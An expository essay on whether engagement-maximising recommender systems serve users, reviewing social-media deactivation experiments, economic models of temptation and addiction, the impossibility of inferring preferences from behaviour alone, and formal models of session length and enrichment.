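Studies that pay people to close their accounts compare using a platform with not using it at all. In a 2020 study, Allcott, Gentzkow and two colleagues found that four weeks without Facebook improved an index of subjective wellbeing by 0.09 standard deviations. That matches the effect of the bonus, which removed a similar amount of time across six apps.

*The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger test, run with Meta before the 2020 American election, of 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. The researchers offered a randomly chosen 27 percent $150 to stay off the platform for six weeks. They offered the others $25 to stay off for the first week only, so the comparison isolates the effect of five more weeks away. At the end, participants said how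 often they had felt happy, depressed or anxious in the past four weeks.

Leaving Facebook improved an index of the three answers by 0.060 standard deviations. Leaving Instagram improved it by 0.041, but that effect was not statistically significant after adjusting for the many outcomes in the wider study. Both effects are small. By comparison, the average psychological intervention in a review the researchers cite improved emotional state by 0.27 standard deviations. Their sample included only people willing to leave for $25 a week. They also warn that the effects might differ over a longer period, outside an election season, or if many people left at once.

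Tracking software showed that people who left Facebook spent most of the freed time on other smartphone apps, and people who left Instagram spent all of it there. Because participants gained little or no time offline, the researchers infer that the improvement came mostly from the difference between these platforms and whatever replaced them. If so, an objective that counts only minutes leaves out something that affects users. But people who left a platform gave up its adverts, its notifications and contact with friends there as well as its recommender, and the study's results don't show which of these mattered.

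These results also don't measure self-control problems. A person might spend exactly as long as she planned on a platform that makes her anxious, or regularly spend longer than she planned on one that cheers her up.

### Wanting everyone to leave

People may also use a platform exactly as much as they planned and still wish it did not exist. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues looked for such people among more than 1,000 American college students in the summer of 2023 (*When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, 2024). They asked TikTok and Instagram users to put a price on four weeks without the platform in three situations. Students who wanted to leave showed this by refusing money to keep the accounts open.

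| Situation | TikTok, average | Instagram, average |
|---|---|---|
| The student leaves alone | Would need $55 | Would need $47 |
| The student leaves after the researchers have asked all other participants at the university to leave | Would need $39 | Would need $37 |
| All participants at the university leave, including the student | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |

Sixty percent of TikTok users and 46 percent of Instagram users would have paid for everyone to leave the platform. Users of map apps answered the same questions and on average wanted everyone to keep the apps, so the way the researchers asked doesn't by itself explain the result. *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026), a policy brief on the same experiment, reports that fear of missing out was the most common reason people gave for staying on a platform they wished didn't exist. It was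 the main reason for 40 percent of these TikTok users and 76 percent of these Instagram users.

The first and third rows together show how the trap works. The average user is $24 worse off using TikTok along with everyone else than she would be on a campus without it. If she alone gives it up, she loses a further $55 and is $79 worse off in total. So she stays, which is the right choice given what the others are doing.

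This is a coordination problem, and it would arise even among people with perfect self-control. Ruth wants one thing at noon and another at night, and a lock on her own phone would hold her to what she wants at noon. The student would still plan to use TikTok if asked a week in advance, so she breaks no plan by using it, and a screen-time limit would not help her. A lock on her phone alone would take her from $24 worse off to $79 worse off, so she wants a lock on everyone's phone.

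Her case also undermines revealed preference in a way that present bias does not. Her choice to use TikTok shows what she prefers and is consistent over time, but her only alternative is to be the one person without it. A recommender's designers can observe that choice every day without learning whether she would rather the platform were gone.

Getting everyone to agree to leave might not be enough. The middle row of the table suggests that even after the others had been asked to leave, the average user would still have had to be paid $39 to follow them. Bursztyn and colleagues compare this to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person does better by taking part whatever the others do, although all would do better if nobody took part. An agreement to quit would then tend to break down unless something enforced it.

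The dollar amounts are less certain than the reasoning behind them. The researchers told students that a campus-wide shutdown would go ahead if two-thirds of the students at their university signed up. No university reached that share, so nobody has observed how students feel after a month in which everyone has left. Only 57 percent of the TikTok users and 46 percent of the Instagram users agreed to take part in the deactivation study, and those who agreed were probably less attached to the platforms. Among Instagram users who declined, 39 percent said they would prefer a world without it, compared with 57 percent of those who took part. The average for Instagram also doesn't show how divided its users were, as the median user would have needed to be paid $10 to accept a shutdown.

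Self-control problems and the collective trap can make each other worse. When Ruth stays up posting, her friends have more to miss by going to bed, and some of them will stay up too and strengthen their own habits. Allcott and colleagues' model treats each person's use as independent of everyone else's. They note that if one person's use increases other people's, self-control problems would account for more of total use than they estimated.

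## Why the same behaviour fits different accounts of what a user wants

The estimate that self-control problems add 48 minutes a day to phone use depends on one model of temptation. Several other economic models of people who break their plans fit an evening like Ruth's about as well. These models differ on whether she makes a mistake when she gives in, and so on what a recommender could do to help her.

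### A planner and a series of doers

Richard Thaler and Hersh Shefrin published the planner-doer model in 1981. Shefrin (2025) describes it as the first formal economic model to divide one person's decisions between two systems, and the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2017) listed the model among Thaler's main contributions when awarding him the Nobel prize in economics. Kleinberg and colleagues have since built a two-system model of platform use.

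In an earlier working paper, *An Economic Theory of Self-Control*, Shefrin and Thaler (1978) modelled each person as one planner and a separate doer for every period of life. Each doer wants to consume as much as possible in its own period and cares about no other. The planner cares about the satisfaction of all the doers, but only the current doer controls what the person consumes. If nothing restrained it, the first doer would borrow against all of the person's future income and spend the money.

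The planner can restrain the doer with rules or with guilt. A rule, such as a ban on borrowing, limits what the doer can do. Guilt makes each extra unit less enjoyable, so the doer stops sooner, but it also reduces his enjoyment of what he does consume. A strict rule makes guilt unnecessary, which is one reason Ruth might prefer a lock on the video app to a stern resolution.

The doer who watches another video gets exactly what he wants, so the evening is a mistake only by the planner's standard. Shefrin and Thaler saw that this standard needs a defence. They imagined a man who at three in the afternoon prefers fish for dinner, but at dinner prefers meat. If he shops at three knowing that his taste will change, buying the fish is rational only if his earlier preference is in some sense "right". They contrasted him with a man who always orders too much in restaurants because he is hungry and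 can smell the kitchen. This second man recognises his over-ordering as a bias, so it makes sense for him to phone in his order at three.

In their view, Strotz favoured people's earlier preferences without saying so. They completed his model by assuming that the person shares this value judgement. Someone who thinks her noon self is a prig does not share it, and under the planner-doer model she has no reason to obey the planner.

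### The book and the feed

Gul and Pesendorfer (2001), in *Temptation and Self-Control*, explained the wish for a lock without splitting the person or changing her preferences. In their model she first chooses a menu, meaning the set of options she will face later, and then chooses one option from it. Each option *x* has a commitment utility *u*(*x*), which is its value to her when nothing else is on offer, and a temptation value *v*(*x*), which measures its pull. The value of a menu *A* is

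*U*(*A*) = max [*u*(*x*) + *v*(*x*)] − max *v*(*y*),

where both maxima run over everything on the menu. She picks the option with the highest *u* + *v*. The formula then subtracts the pull of the most tempting thing on the menu, whether she takes it or not. If she takes it, its *v* cancels out and she is left with its *u*. If she resists, she pays the difference in *v*, which Gul and Pesendorfer interpret as the cost of self-control.

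Suppose Ruth can read a book with *u* = 8 and *v* = 0, or scroll a feed with *u* = 5 and *v* = 4. If only the book is available, it is worth 8 to her. If both are available, she scrolls because the feed's total of 9 exceeds the book's 8, and she gets 9 − 4 = 5. If someone makes her read the book while the feed stays in view, she gets 8 − 4 = 4.

Ruth would behave the same way if she were present-biased. If the book's 8 arrives tomorrow and the feed's 5 arrives now, the calculation is the same as for the video and the early night, so she scrolls. Under the long-run criterion, the book is still worth 8 and the feed 5.

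| What happens | Gul and Pesendorfer | Present bias, long-run criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth has only the book | 8 | 8 |
| She has both and takes the feed | 5 | 5 |
| She has both and someone holds her to the book | 4 | 8 |

Removing the feed makes her better off by 3 in either model. Steering her away from it while it stays available makes her better off by 3 if she is present-biased, but worse off by 1 if Gul and Pesendorfer are right. A designer who sees only that she planned to read and then scrolled cannot tell whether a prompt to return to the book, with the feed still one tap away, would help or hurt her.

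Under Gul and Pesendorfer's formula, Ruth makes no mistake by giving in, because resisting would take 4 from her utility and add only 3. If anyone made a mistake, it was whoever put the feed in front of her.

The formula also implies a harm that does not appear in engagement data. Suppose the feed's pull is 2 instead of 4. The book now scores 8 against the feed's 7, so she reads, but she gets only 6 because resisting the feed subtracts 2. In general, when both are available, she gets 8 − *v* or 5, whichever is larger, where *v* is the feed's pull. Reducing the pull from 4 to 3.5 does nothing for her, while reducing it from 2 to 1 makes her better off by 1, even though she doesn't open the feed at either of those last two levels.

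Evidence can sometimes distinguish the two models. A sophisticated present-biased person who expects to read the book anyway gains nothing from having the feed removed, so of the two, only Gul and Pesendorfer's model explains why someone would pay to remove a temptation she reliably resists.

No such test exists for people who can't resist temptation at all. Gul and Pesendorfer described a person who always takes the most tempting option but judges the result by *u*. She makes the same choices as a person in Strotz's model, whose preferences change between morning and night. In Strotz's model, removing the feed pleases one of her two selves and frustrates the other, so it is never a clear gain. In Gul and Pesendorfer's model, she is one person throughout, and removing the feed makes her unambiguously better off. The same behaviour therefore supports different conclusions about what is good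 for her.

The formula assumes that only the most tempting item on the menu counts, so a thousand posts tempt Ruth no more than the most tempting one would alone. This assumption suits a plate of food better than a feed. Gul and Pesendorfer acknowledged that temptation might accumulate as the menu grows, or vary at random, but excluded both possibilities to keep the model close to standard theory. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini later argued in *Temptation-Driven Preferences* that the axiom behind these exclusions rules out plausible kinds of temptation.

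### Addiction without a mistake

Addicts seem to be the clearest case of people acting against their own interest. Becker and Murphy (1988), in *A Theory of Rational Addiction*, claimed that even strong addictions are usually rational, by which they meant that the addict follows a consistent plan and has stable preferences. In the simplest version of their model, past consumption builds up a stock *S* according to

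rate of change of *S* = *c* − *dS*,

where *c* is current consumption and *d* is the rate at which its effects wear off. A person's satisfaction depends on both *c* and *S*. When the good is harmful, a larger stock leaves her less satisfied with any given amount, but it may also make the next unit more valuable to her. Becker and Murphy call a person potentially addicted to a good if consuming more of it now leads her to consume more of it later. On that definition people can become addicted to music, work, television, jogging and religion.

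A rational consumer takes the stock into account. For her, the full price of an hour on the feed is its market price plus the value of any harm it does to her later satisfaction and earnings. If Ruth foresees that a month of scrolling will make other evenings duller, and still thinks it worth having, she may become addicted without making a mistake. In that case, removing the feed would only take away the option she likes best.

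Becker and Murphy use "rational" to mean only that a person's plan is consistent. They allow people to discount the future as heavily as they like, so someone who gives it no weight is "rational" to ignore the future consequences of her choices.

The theory predicts that smokers, because they look ahead, will cut down before a price rise that they know is coming. Gruber and Kőszegi tested this in *Is Addiction "Rational"?*, using American state taxes that legislators had passed but that had not yet taken effect, and found that smoking did fall in advance. But a smoker with a β of 0.7 would also cut down early, because he still cares about next year, though less. The finding is evidence of foresight, which people with self-control problems can also have.

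Rational addiction fits phone use less well. People in the phone experiment did little to prepare for the bonus, although forward-looking people would have. The theory also can't explain why many participants would have given up money to keep their screen-time limits, because a limit can only remove options from someone who would have chosen well without it. The theory might still describe some participants who would have given up nothing, but naive people would have answered the same way.

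### Cues that make the brain misfire

Bernheim and Rangel (2004), in *Addiction and Cue-Triggered Decision Processes*, took a position between these views. They assumed that addicts' use is often a mistake, that experience makes people sensitive to cues that trigger mistaken use, and that addicts understand this and try to manage it. A cue may put a person into a "hot" mode. In this mode, according to an outline of the paper, *Bernheim and Rangel (2004) on Cues and Addiction* (2015), she consumes the substance whatever her preferences are. In an early draft, *Addiction, Cognition, and the Visceral Brain* (2002), they explained that cues change how the brain represents the decision without changing the underlying preferences.

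*From neuroscience to public policy* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2005), a companion paper for policymakers, describes the neuroscience. The brain has a fast mechanism that forecasts short-term rewards from past experience, and slower reasoning that can override it. With ordinary goods, the fast mechanism learns from how rewarding they turned out to be. Addictive substances also act on the mechanism directly, so it can drive a person towards a drug for reasons other than the pleasure the drug brings.

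On this account, the same person may smoke one cigarette rationally and the next by mistake, and the two would look alike in a record of what she smoked. Bernheim and Rangel therefore used other evidence. In 2000, 70 percent of American smokers said they wanted to quit completely, and 41 percent tried to quit and stopped for at least a day, but only 4.7 percent stopped for more than three months. Addicts relapse more often around cues connected with their past use. They also describe their use as a mistake, sometimes while they are using.

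This model has different policy implications from the others. A tax on use in the hot mode takes an addict's money without stopping her, and Bernheim and Rangel warn that taxes on addictive substances can do harm in some circumstances. They favour limits on cues, such as restrictions on advertising. For a video app, the equivalent might be to stop sending notifications at night without changing the feed.

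It is uncertain whether the model applies to feeds. Bernheim and Rangel mention a debate over whether television and internet use can be clinically addictive, but their evidence concerns substances that act on the brain chemically. Participants in the phone experiment cut their use sharply when paid to. They would not have responded so strongly if they had scrolled mainly in a state where incentives didn't affect them, unless the money led them to mute their notifications or leave the phone in another room.

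### Any behaviour fits any reward

Experiments on prices, locks and cues can rule out some of these models for some people. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour alone can never identify a single model. They were writing about inverse reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program infers a person's goals from their behaviour.

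Their setup has three parts. A policy states what the person does in every situation. A reward function represents what the person wants by assigning a number between −1 and 1 to every action in every situation. A planner is a rule that turns any reward function into a policy, and it contains all the person's rationality, biases and habits. A planner *p* and a reward function *R* fit a policy π if *p*(*R*) = π.

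Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. One such planner produces the policy whatever the reward. More observation cannot show which reward function is the person's, because they already assume that the observer knows the policy perfectly and can predict everything the person will do.

Ruth's policy is to plan on the book at noon and take the feed at night. At least three very different accounts fit it.

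- She is perfectly rational. Her reward is 1 for whatever she does in each situation and 0 for anything else, and she picks the action with the highest reward.
- She is perfectly anti-rational. Every reward has the opposite sign, and she picks the action with the lowest.
- She is a creature of habit. Her reward is always 0, and she would do the same things whatever it was.

Under the first account, the feed at night is the best thing for Ruth, under the second it is the worst, and under the third nothing matters to her. A designer who assumes that users always do what benefits them most has adopted the first account. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that a person described this way has no regret in any situation, meaning that her behaviour never falls short of the best she could have done, so under this account Ruth has never made a mistake.

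They also use a result by Everitt and colleagues to show that if a person's reward function could be anything, then whatever a machine does on her behalf, its regret under some possible reward function is at least half the worst possible regret.

### Why simplicity does not help

Nobody believes that Ruth systematically does what she hates. When too many explanations fit, people usually apply Occam's razor and prefer the simple ones, which works for many similar problems in machine learning. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given object.

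They argued that no planner and reward that fit Ruth's behaviour can be much simpler than the behaviour itself, because a program that contains them needs only one more instruction, applying the planner to the reward, to produce the behaviour. They added that each of the three accounts above takes only a few lines to build from the behaviour, since "pick the highest" and "always do this" are both short programs. These accounts are therefore about as simple as any account that fits.

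The third step deals with the account we want to recover, in which Ruth wants certain things and pursues them with certain biases. If we reverse the sign of her reward and have the planner reverse it again before using it, her behaviour stays the same and the program is barely longer. We therefore cannot use simplicity to distinguish what she wants from its exact opposite.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that any sensible account is much more complex than the three crude ones, which would mean that Occam's razor favours the wrong answers. A full account of Ruth would have to record how strong each bias is in each situation and explain why, for example, irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. It would also have to settle questions that people disagree about. In a 1974 study by Slovic and Tversky, participants disagreed about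 which choice in a famous puzzle was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side.

The main result holds even if the conjecture is false, because a sensible account as short as the crude ones would only tie with them. A different weakness is that program length depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the sensible account is a single character and all the others are enormous. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages as unreasonable, though they concede that nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable. In any case, designing a language to favour the right account would require already knowing which account is right.

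People can often tell what someone else wants, and they often agree about it. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that they did not learn from observing behaviour. These "normative assumptions", as they call them, are beliefs about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational. They compare their result to David Hume's argument that no description of what is can establish what ought to be.

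The comparison is only partly right. Whether Ruth is a creature of habit is a question about her mind, and psychologists might answer it with evidence other than her behaviour. But finding out which process produced a choice does not settle whether that choice should count. Bernheim and Rangel can show that a cue triggered a relapse. To call the relapse a mistake, they also have to assume that choices made by a malfunctioning process should not count.

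### What each way out assumes

Many programs that infer preferences assume that people are noisily rational, meaning they choose better options more often but make random errors. In the standard version, the probability of choosing an option is proportional to the exponential of its value. Suppose that on nine of ten days Ruth plans at noon to read the book, and on eight of the ten nights she chooses the feed. Odds of nine to one at noon put the book ahead by ln 9, or about 2.2. Odds of four to one at night put the feed ahead by ln 4, or about 1.4. A program that assumes one set of values and pools the twenty choices finds eleven for the book and nine for the feed, which puts the book ahead by only 0.2. It treats the difference between noon and night as noise.

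Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016) replaced random errors with specific biases, such as planning only a short way ahead or overweighting the near future. As Armstrong and Mindermann describe it, their program estimates the biases and the preferences together. This fits people like Ruth much better, but someone must first decide what counts as a bias. One account of her twenty choices puts the book ahead by 2.2 and adds 3.6 to the feed at night, because it is immediate. Another puts the feed ahead by 1.4 and adds 3.6 to the book at noon, because people like to think of themselves as readers. Both predict odds of nine to one for the book at noon and four to one for the feed at night. A program that allows only for present bias will find the first account, because its designers have excluded the second.

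Shah and co-authors (2019) tried to learn the biases from data instead of listing them. Armstrong and Mindermann, who discuss an early version, call it a promising first try. The program starts with a planner close to noisy rationality and adjusts it to fit a person who errs systematically. Starting there rules out the anti-rational Ruth, but it assumes that people are nearly rational, and somebody has to choose how near. The other assumption Armstrong and Mindermann describe is that the program can learn the planner from examples in which the reward is already known. That is reasonable for a board game, where everyone knows what winning is. For Ruth, somebody would already have to know what was good for her on a set of evenings, and she would need to have the same biases on those evenings as on all the others.

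Commitment choices seem more promising, because a person who asks for a lock appears to be reporting her own mistake. Gul and Pesendorfer proved that choices among menus reveal both rankings, *u* and *v*, if those choices obey their axioms. Suppose the feed's pull is 2 and Ruth resists it. The book alone is worth 8 and the book with the feed is worth 6, so she would give up 2 to have the feed removed, which is exactly its pull. When she gives in, she would give up 3 to have it removed, but this is only the difference in *u* between the book and the feed, and the pull could be any amount above 3.

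The argument assumes that Ruth foresees her temptations correctly and that the ranking she uses when choosing menus is the one that measures her good. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies to the second assumption because buying a lock is one more action in her policy, and an anti-rational Ruth would buy it because it made her worse off. The man who buys fish at three is a less fanciful example of the problem. His purchase shows that his afternoon self can bind his evening self, but his evening self might have hidden the fish if it had the chance.

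Recent work uses evidence beyond choices. *A foundation for cue-triggered behavior* presents a dual-self model of cues and fully characterises it with conditions that combine choices with other data. Anwar and colleagues use ratings to separate an item's enrichment from its temptation. In their model, a user's choice and her later rating each depend on a weighted average of enrichment and temptation. They assume that every user gives enrichment more weight when rating than when choosing, since people usually reflect more when they rate.

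Suppose a video scores 6 when Ruth chooses and 4 when she rates it. If enrichment has a weight of 0.25 in her choices and 0.75 in her ratings, the only solution is an enrichment of 3 and a temptation of 7:

0.25 × 3 + 0.75 × 7 = 6 and 0.75 × 3 + 0.25 × 7 = 4.

Swapping the weights gives the video an enrichment of 7 and a temptation of 3. Both sets of weights predict the same scores for every item, so no amount of data on choices and ratings could show which set is right. The video counts as a temptation only if we assume that ratings give more weight to enrichment. That assumption is plausible for someone who rates a film the next morning, but less so for someone who gives a documentary five stars because she would like to be a person who enjoys it.

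Some theorists hope to derive the planner from the limits of the brain. An apparent bias might have been the best use of scarce attention in the environments where people evolved. Armstrong and Mindermann think this derivation would be extremely difficult in practice, and it would require people's goals to roughly match reproductive success. But Ruth may reasonably want things that don't help her reproduce.

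Economists face the same difficulty when they model preferences and errors separately. Bernheim (2016), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, notes that common definitions of a mistake are circular, because analysts identify mistakes as choices that conflict with a person's true preferences and infer those preferences from the choices that aren't mistakes. To avoid this circularity, they must take a position on how people make decisions, and he admits that they often have too little basis for it.

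## What happens when engagement is taken for wellbeing

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares a platform that infers what its users want from their behaviour to a party host who refills a bowl of chips because a guest keeps emptying it. The guest goes home wishing she had eaten less. The paper's model assumes that the platform, like the host, acts solely for its users' good, so anything that goes wrong in the model comes from mistaking behaviour for preference rather than from pursuing advertising revenue. Refilling a bowl of salad would probably have been fine, and much of the paper is about how a platform can tell the two cases apart.

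### A session in two phases

In the model, a user sees a stream of items one at a time, and two systems make her decisions. System 2 looks ahead and decides whether to open the app, while system 1 only reacts to the current item. Each item appeals to system 1 with probability *p*, and when it does, she moves on to the next one without considering whether to stop. Otherwise, system 2 decides whether she stays.

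An item is worth *v* on average to system 2 while system 2 is still interested. After each item, system 2 stays interested with probability *q*. Once it loses interest, further items in that session are worth nothing to it. Each item also takes time that would have been worth *W* elsewhere. Kleinberg and colleagues call *p* the content's "moreishness" and *q* its span.

Suppose *v* is 2, *W* is 1 and *q* is 0.8. The first phase of the session ends when system 2 has had enough, after an average of 1/(1 − *q*) = 5 items. Each item is worth *v* − *W* = 1 more to her than her time elsewhere, so the phase is worth 5 to her on average.

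In the second phase she has had enough, but she can leave only when an item fails to appeal to system 1. She sees at least one extra item with probability *p*, at least two with probability *p*², and so on. The expected number of extra items is *p* + *p*² + *p*³ + … = *p*/(1 − *p*), and each costs her *W*. Putting the two phases together gives

expected utility = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*),

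expected session length = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*).

If the first expression is negative, system 2 foresees a bad session and doesn't open the app, so utility and length are both 0.

| Moreishness *p* | Extra items | Session length | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 4 | 9 | 1 |
| 5/6 | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| Above 5/6 | She stays away | 0 | 0 |

The five items she wants add 5 to her gain from a visit, and each extra item subtracts 1, so five extra items bring her gain to zero. Until then, the platform can lengthen her session by making the content a little more moreish, so session length peaks exactly where her gain reaches zero. If the platform raises *p* step by step and tests each change, sessions will grow from 5 items to 10, and every test will look like a success until the last, when she quits "cold turkey".

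Real users would quit at different points, because the value of their time elsewhere differs. For someone whose *W* is 0.5, the first phase is worth 7.5 and each extra item reduces that value by only 0.5. It takes 15 extra items to cancel the value of the first phase, so she stays until *p* reaches 15/16 and her sessions are 20 items long. Under this model, a platform that maximises session length keeps people with the poorest alternatives the longest.

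The model also assumes that she estimates the value of a visit correctly. Suppose *p* is 0.9 but she believes it is 0.8, like the partially naive people who underestimate their own present bias. She opens the app expecting a utility of 1, but her sessions average 14 items and leave her 4 worse off on average. When a platform maximises session length, average utility is therefore sure to stay at or above zero only for people who know themselves well. For someone like her it can fall below zero, and the platform gets no warning until she notices.

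Platforms have some longer experiments to learn from. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports broad agreement among industry experts that short-run and long-run effects rarely have opposite signs, with changes to clickbait and other signs of content quality among the exceptions.

### When longer sessions are better

For other content, length and utility rise together. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of calculus tutorials, where the most viewed one might simply be the best. If *p* stays at 0 and the span *q* rises from 0.8 to 5/6, the average session grows from 5 items to 6 and utility also grows from 5 to 6. Raising *p* from 0 to 0.5 lengthens sessions by the same amount but lowers utility to 4. The platform can't tell from session lengths alone which change it has made.

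Moreishness and value may also rise together, since a joke that keeps someone watching may be one she is glad to have heard. Suppose *v* is 2 + *p*, with *W* and *q* as before. Utility now rises with *p* at first, reaching about 6.5 when *p* is 0.55 and the session is 6.2 items long. After that, the loss from watching more items exceeds the gain from better jokes. Sessions keep getting longer until *p* is about 0.90, when she watches 14.5 items and gains nothing. On this content, higher engagement therefore indicates higher utility only up to a session length of 6.2 items, after which it indicates lower utility.

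Engagement can mislead a designer even about users with perfect self-control. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that the content that maximises session length can differ from the content that maximises utility in only two ways. It can be more moreish, or it can have a longer span and a lower value per item. The second doesn't require any impulsiveness. Suppose that a short tutorial has a *v* of 3 and a *q* of 0.5, while a padded series on the same subject has a *v* of 1.2 and a *q* of 0.9. With *p* at 0, the tutorial holds a viewer for 2 items and is worth 4 to her, while the series holds her for 10 and is worth 2. If the series is all she can find, she is right to watch it, because each part is worth slightly more than her time elsewhere. But a platform that ranks by session length will show her the series even when the tutorial is available.

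Kleinberg and colleagues also prove a result in favour of engagement. If no content is very moreish and all of it has roughly the same value per item, maximising session length comes close to maximising utility. For example, suppose *p* never exceeds 0.1, *v* is always within 0.05 of 2, and the user's best session is 5 items long. She then loses at most about 0.73 of the roughly 5 in utility that the best session would give her. But a designer would have to know *p* and *v* to use this guarantee, and session lengths don't reveal them. They suggest supplementing behavioural data, for instance with surveys.

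### Breaks, thumbnails and refusing to click

The model can also predict the effects of design features. A feed that mixes several kinds of content behaves as if it had the weighted average of their *p*, *q* and *v*. Kleinberg and colleagues treat a reminder to take a break as an item with low moreishness, low value and a long span, because it doesn't satisfy what the user came for.

Suppose a break takes as long as an ordinary item, has a *p* and a *v* of 0 and a *q* of 1, and fills one slot in ten. On the feed with a *p* of 0.8, the averages become 0.72 for *p*, 0.82 for *q* and 1.8 for *v*. The user's utility rises from 1 to about 1.9, and her session shortens from 9 items to about 8.1. But on the feed with a *p* of 0, the same breaks lower her utility from 5 to about 4.4, because they interrupt someone who would have stopped on her own. Whether to interrupt a user therefore depends on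 what she is watching. Autoplay has the opposite effect to a break, because it makes system 2 less likely to regain control.

Showing a user several thumbnails makes it likelier that one is worth watching, but also that one will catch system 1's attention. If each thumbnail has a 30 percent chance of catching it, there is a 76 percent chance that at least one of four will. In Kleinberg and colleagues' calculations, maximising session length tended to take more thumbnails than maximising utility. They also constructed a case in which it took fewer, because the risk of getting sucked in made the user pickier about staying.

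Users might try to fix the feed themselves by refusing content that tempts them. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, studies this using an extension of the model in which system 2 decides whether to engage and system 1 decides for how long. In one of the paper's examples, a person wants calm music while working but is also a fan of a singer whose songs distract her. Suppose a song by the singer keeps her listening for ten tracks, while calm music keeps her listening for four. An algorithm that maximises listening will offer the singer unless she refuses more than 60 percent of the time, and each time she refuses, she misses some music she would have liked.

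Shirali proves that skipping items to steer the algorithm is worthwhile only for users who look far enough ahead. Other users end up adapting to the algorithm's objective. Giving users a way to object to an item without skipping it can greatly reduce the foresight they need. An extra click would work, even if it takes a little effort and brings no benefit in itself.

### The pleasure that the model leaves out

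In the model, each item has a value to both system 1 and system 2. System 1's value determines whether the user continues, but it doesn't count toward her utility. Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge that one could describe such a person as having two inconsistent sets of preferences, but they choose to treat system 2's as her "actual" preferences and system 1's as an obstacle to satisfying them. This is a normative assumption, similar to siding with Ruth at noon against Ruth at night. The conclusion that longer sessions can be bad for users depends on this assumption.

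To see how much depends on it, suppose that each extra item also gives her a pleasure worth *c*, and that this pleasure counts towards her good. Kleinberg and colleagues do not consider this case. Each extra item now changes her utility by *c* − *W*, where before it cost her *W*, so her total is

(*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) + (*c* − *W*)*p*/(1 − *p*).

At a *p* of 0.8 she watches four extra items.

| Pleasure *c* from each extra item | First phase | Four extra items | Total |
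|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | −4 | 1 |
| 1 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 1.5 | 5 | +2 | 7 |

When *c* equals *W*, the extra items neither help nor harm her. When *c* is greater than *W*, longer sessions are better for her, so a platform that lengthens them by making its content more moreish benefits her. Quitting can then be a mistake. If system 2 ignores *c* when deciding whether to open the app, she stays away once *p* passes 5/6, even though a visit at that point would be worth 7.5 to her with *c* included at 1.5.

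She behaves the same way in all three rows, watching nine items on average whatever *c* is, so no amount of session data could show which row describes her.

The calculation leaves out system 1's pleasure in the earlier items. Including it would raise all three totals, probably by more on moreish feeds, where more items appeal to system 1. More moreish content might then be better for her even if *c* were slightly below *W*.

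Part of the disagreement about *c* is empirical, because a user can tell a researcher how much she enjoys her ninth video. She may enjoy it very little if she is watching in a daze, or a lot if she is laughing at it. But suppose she does enjoy it, and would still have stopped at five if system 2 had been in control. A defender of the original model can say that system 2's judgment already took the pleasure into account and found it not worth her time. The obvious reply is that this assumes system 2's judgment should settle what the pleasure is worth, which is the point in dispute.

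### When the best item sends people elsewhere

Unlike Kleinberg and colleagues, who study how long people stay, Anwar and colleagues study what people pick. They therefore consider their model better suited to Netflix or YouTube than to a social feed, where recommending a post almost guarantees that the user sees it. In their model, a user picks the option with the highest choice score, which is a weighted average of its enrichment and temptation. Each time she chooses, she can pick a recommended item or one outside option, which is something she could do off the platform.

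They illustrate the problem with a user whose alternative is online gambling. Suppose she gives enrichment a weight of 0.25 and temptation 0.75, and her options have the invented values below. The last row is for a different evening, when her alternative is revising for an exam.

| Option | Enrichment | Temptation | Choice score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lecture on language models | 9 | 2 | 3.75 |
| *MythBusters*, a popular science show | 5 | 7 | 6.5 |
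| Cat video | 2 | 9 | 7.25 |
| Gambling, off the platform | 1 | 8 | 6.25 |
| Exam revision, off the platform | 12 | 2 | 4.5 |

If the recommender offers only the lecture, which is the most enriching item it has, she gambles and gets an enrichment of 1. If it offers only *MythBusters*, she watches it and gets 5. If it offers both *MythBusters* and the cat video, she picks the cat video and gets 2, which is still more than she gets when offered the lecture, but less than she gets when offered *MythBusters* alone. In standard recommender theory, an extra recommendation can't make users worse off, because they can ignore it.

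On the evening before the exam, the lecture is the right recommendation because it is too dull to keep her from revising. She closes the app and gets 12, whereas *MythBusters* would have kept her watching. Anwar and colleagues say that a recommender in this position should offer something minimally tempting or nothing at all, which would require a company to give up views deliberately.

The recommender usually won't know which alternative she has tonight. Anwar and colleagues prove that the best strategy is then "locally greedy", which means recommending the item with the highest expected enrichment in that round alone, counting what she gets if she turns it down. If gambling and revision are equally likely, recommending the lecture gives her an average enrichment of 6.5 and recommending *MythBusters* gives her 5, so the recommender offers the lecture. Once the chance of gambling exceeds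 7/11, or about 64 percent, it should switch to *MythBusters*.

Planning further ahead gains nothing in this model because a choice affects later rounds only by making the item she watched unavailable. Watching a cat video tonight doesn't make her want cat videos more tomorrow. Where use is habit-forming, as Allcott and colleagues found for social media, a rule based only on tonight's outcome may no longer be best.

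### Testing the rule on film ratings

Anwar and colleagues first tested their rule on 1,000 simulated users choosing among 250 items and 100 outside options. The rule enriched users more than ranking by clicks, ratings, temptation or enrichment alone. When the platform's items were on average more enriching and less tempting than the outside options, ranking by clicks also enriched users more than ranking by enrichment, because it kept them on the platform. Engagement can therefore be the better objective, even for enriching users, if what they would do otherwise is bad enough.

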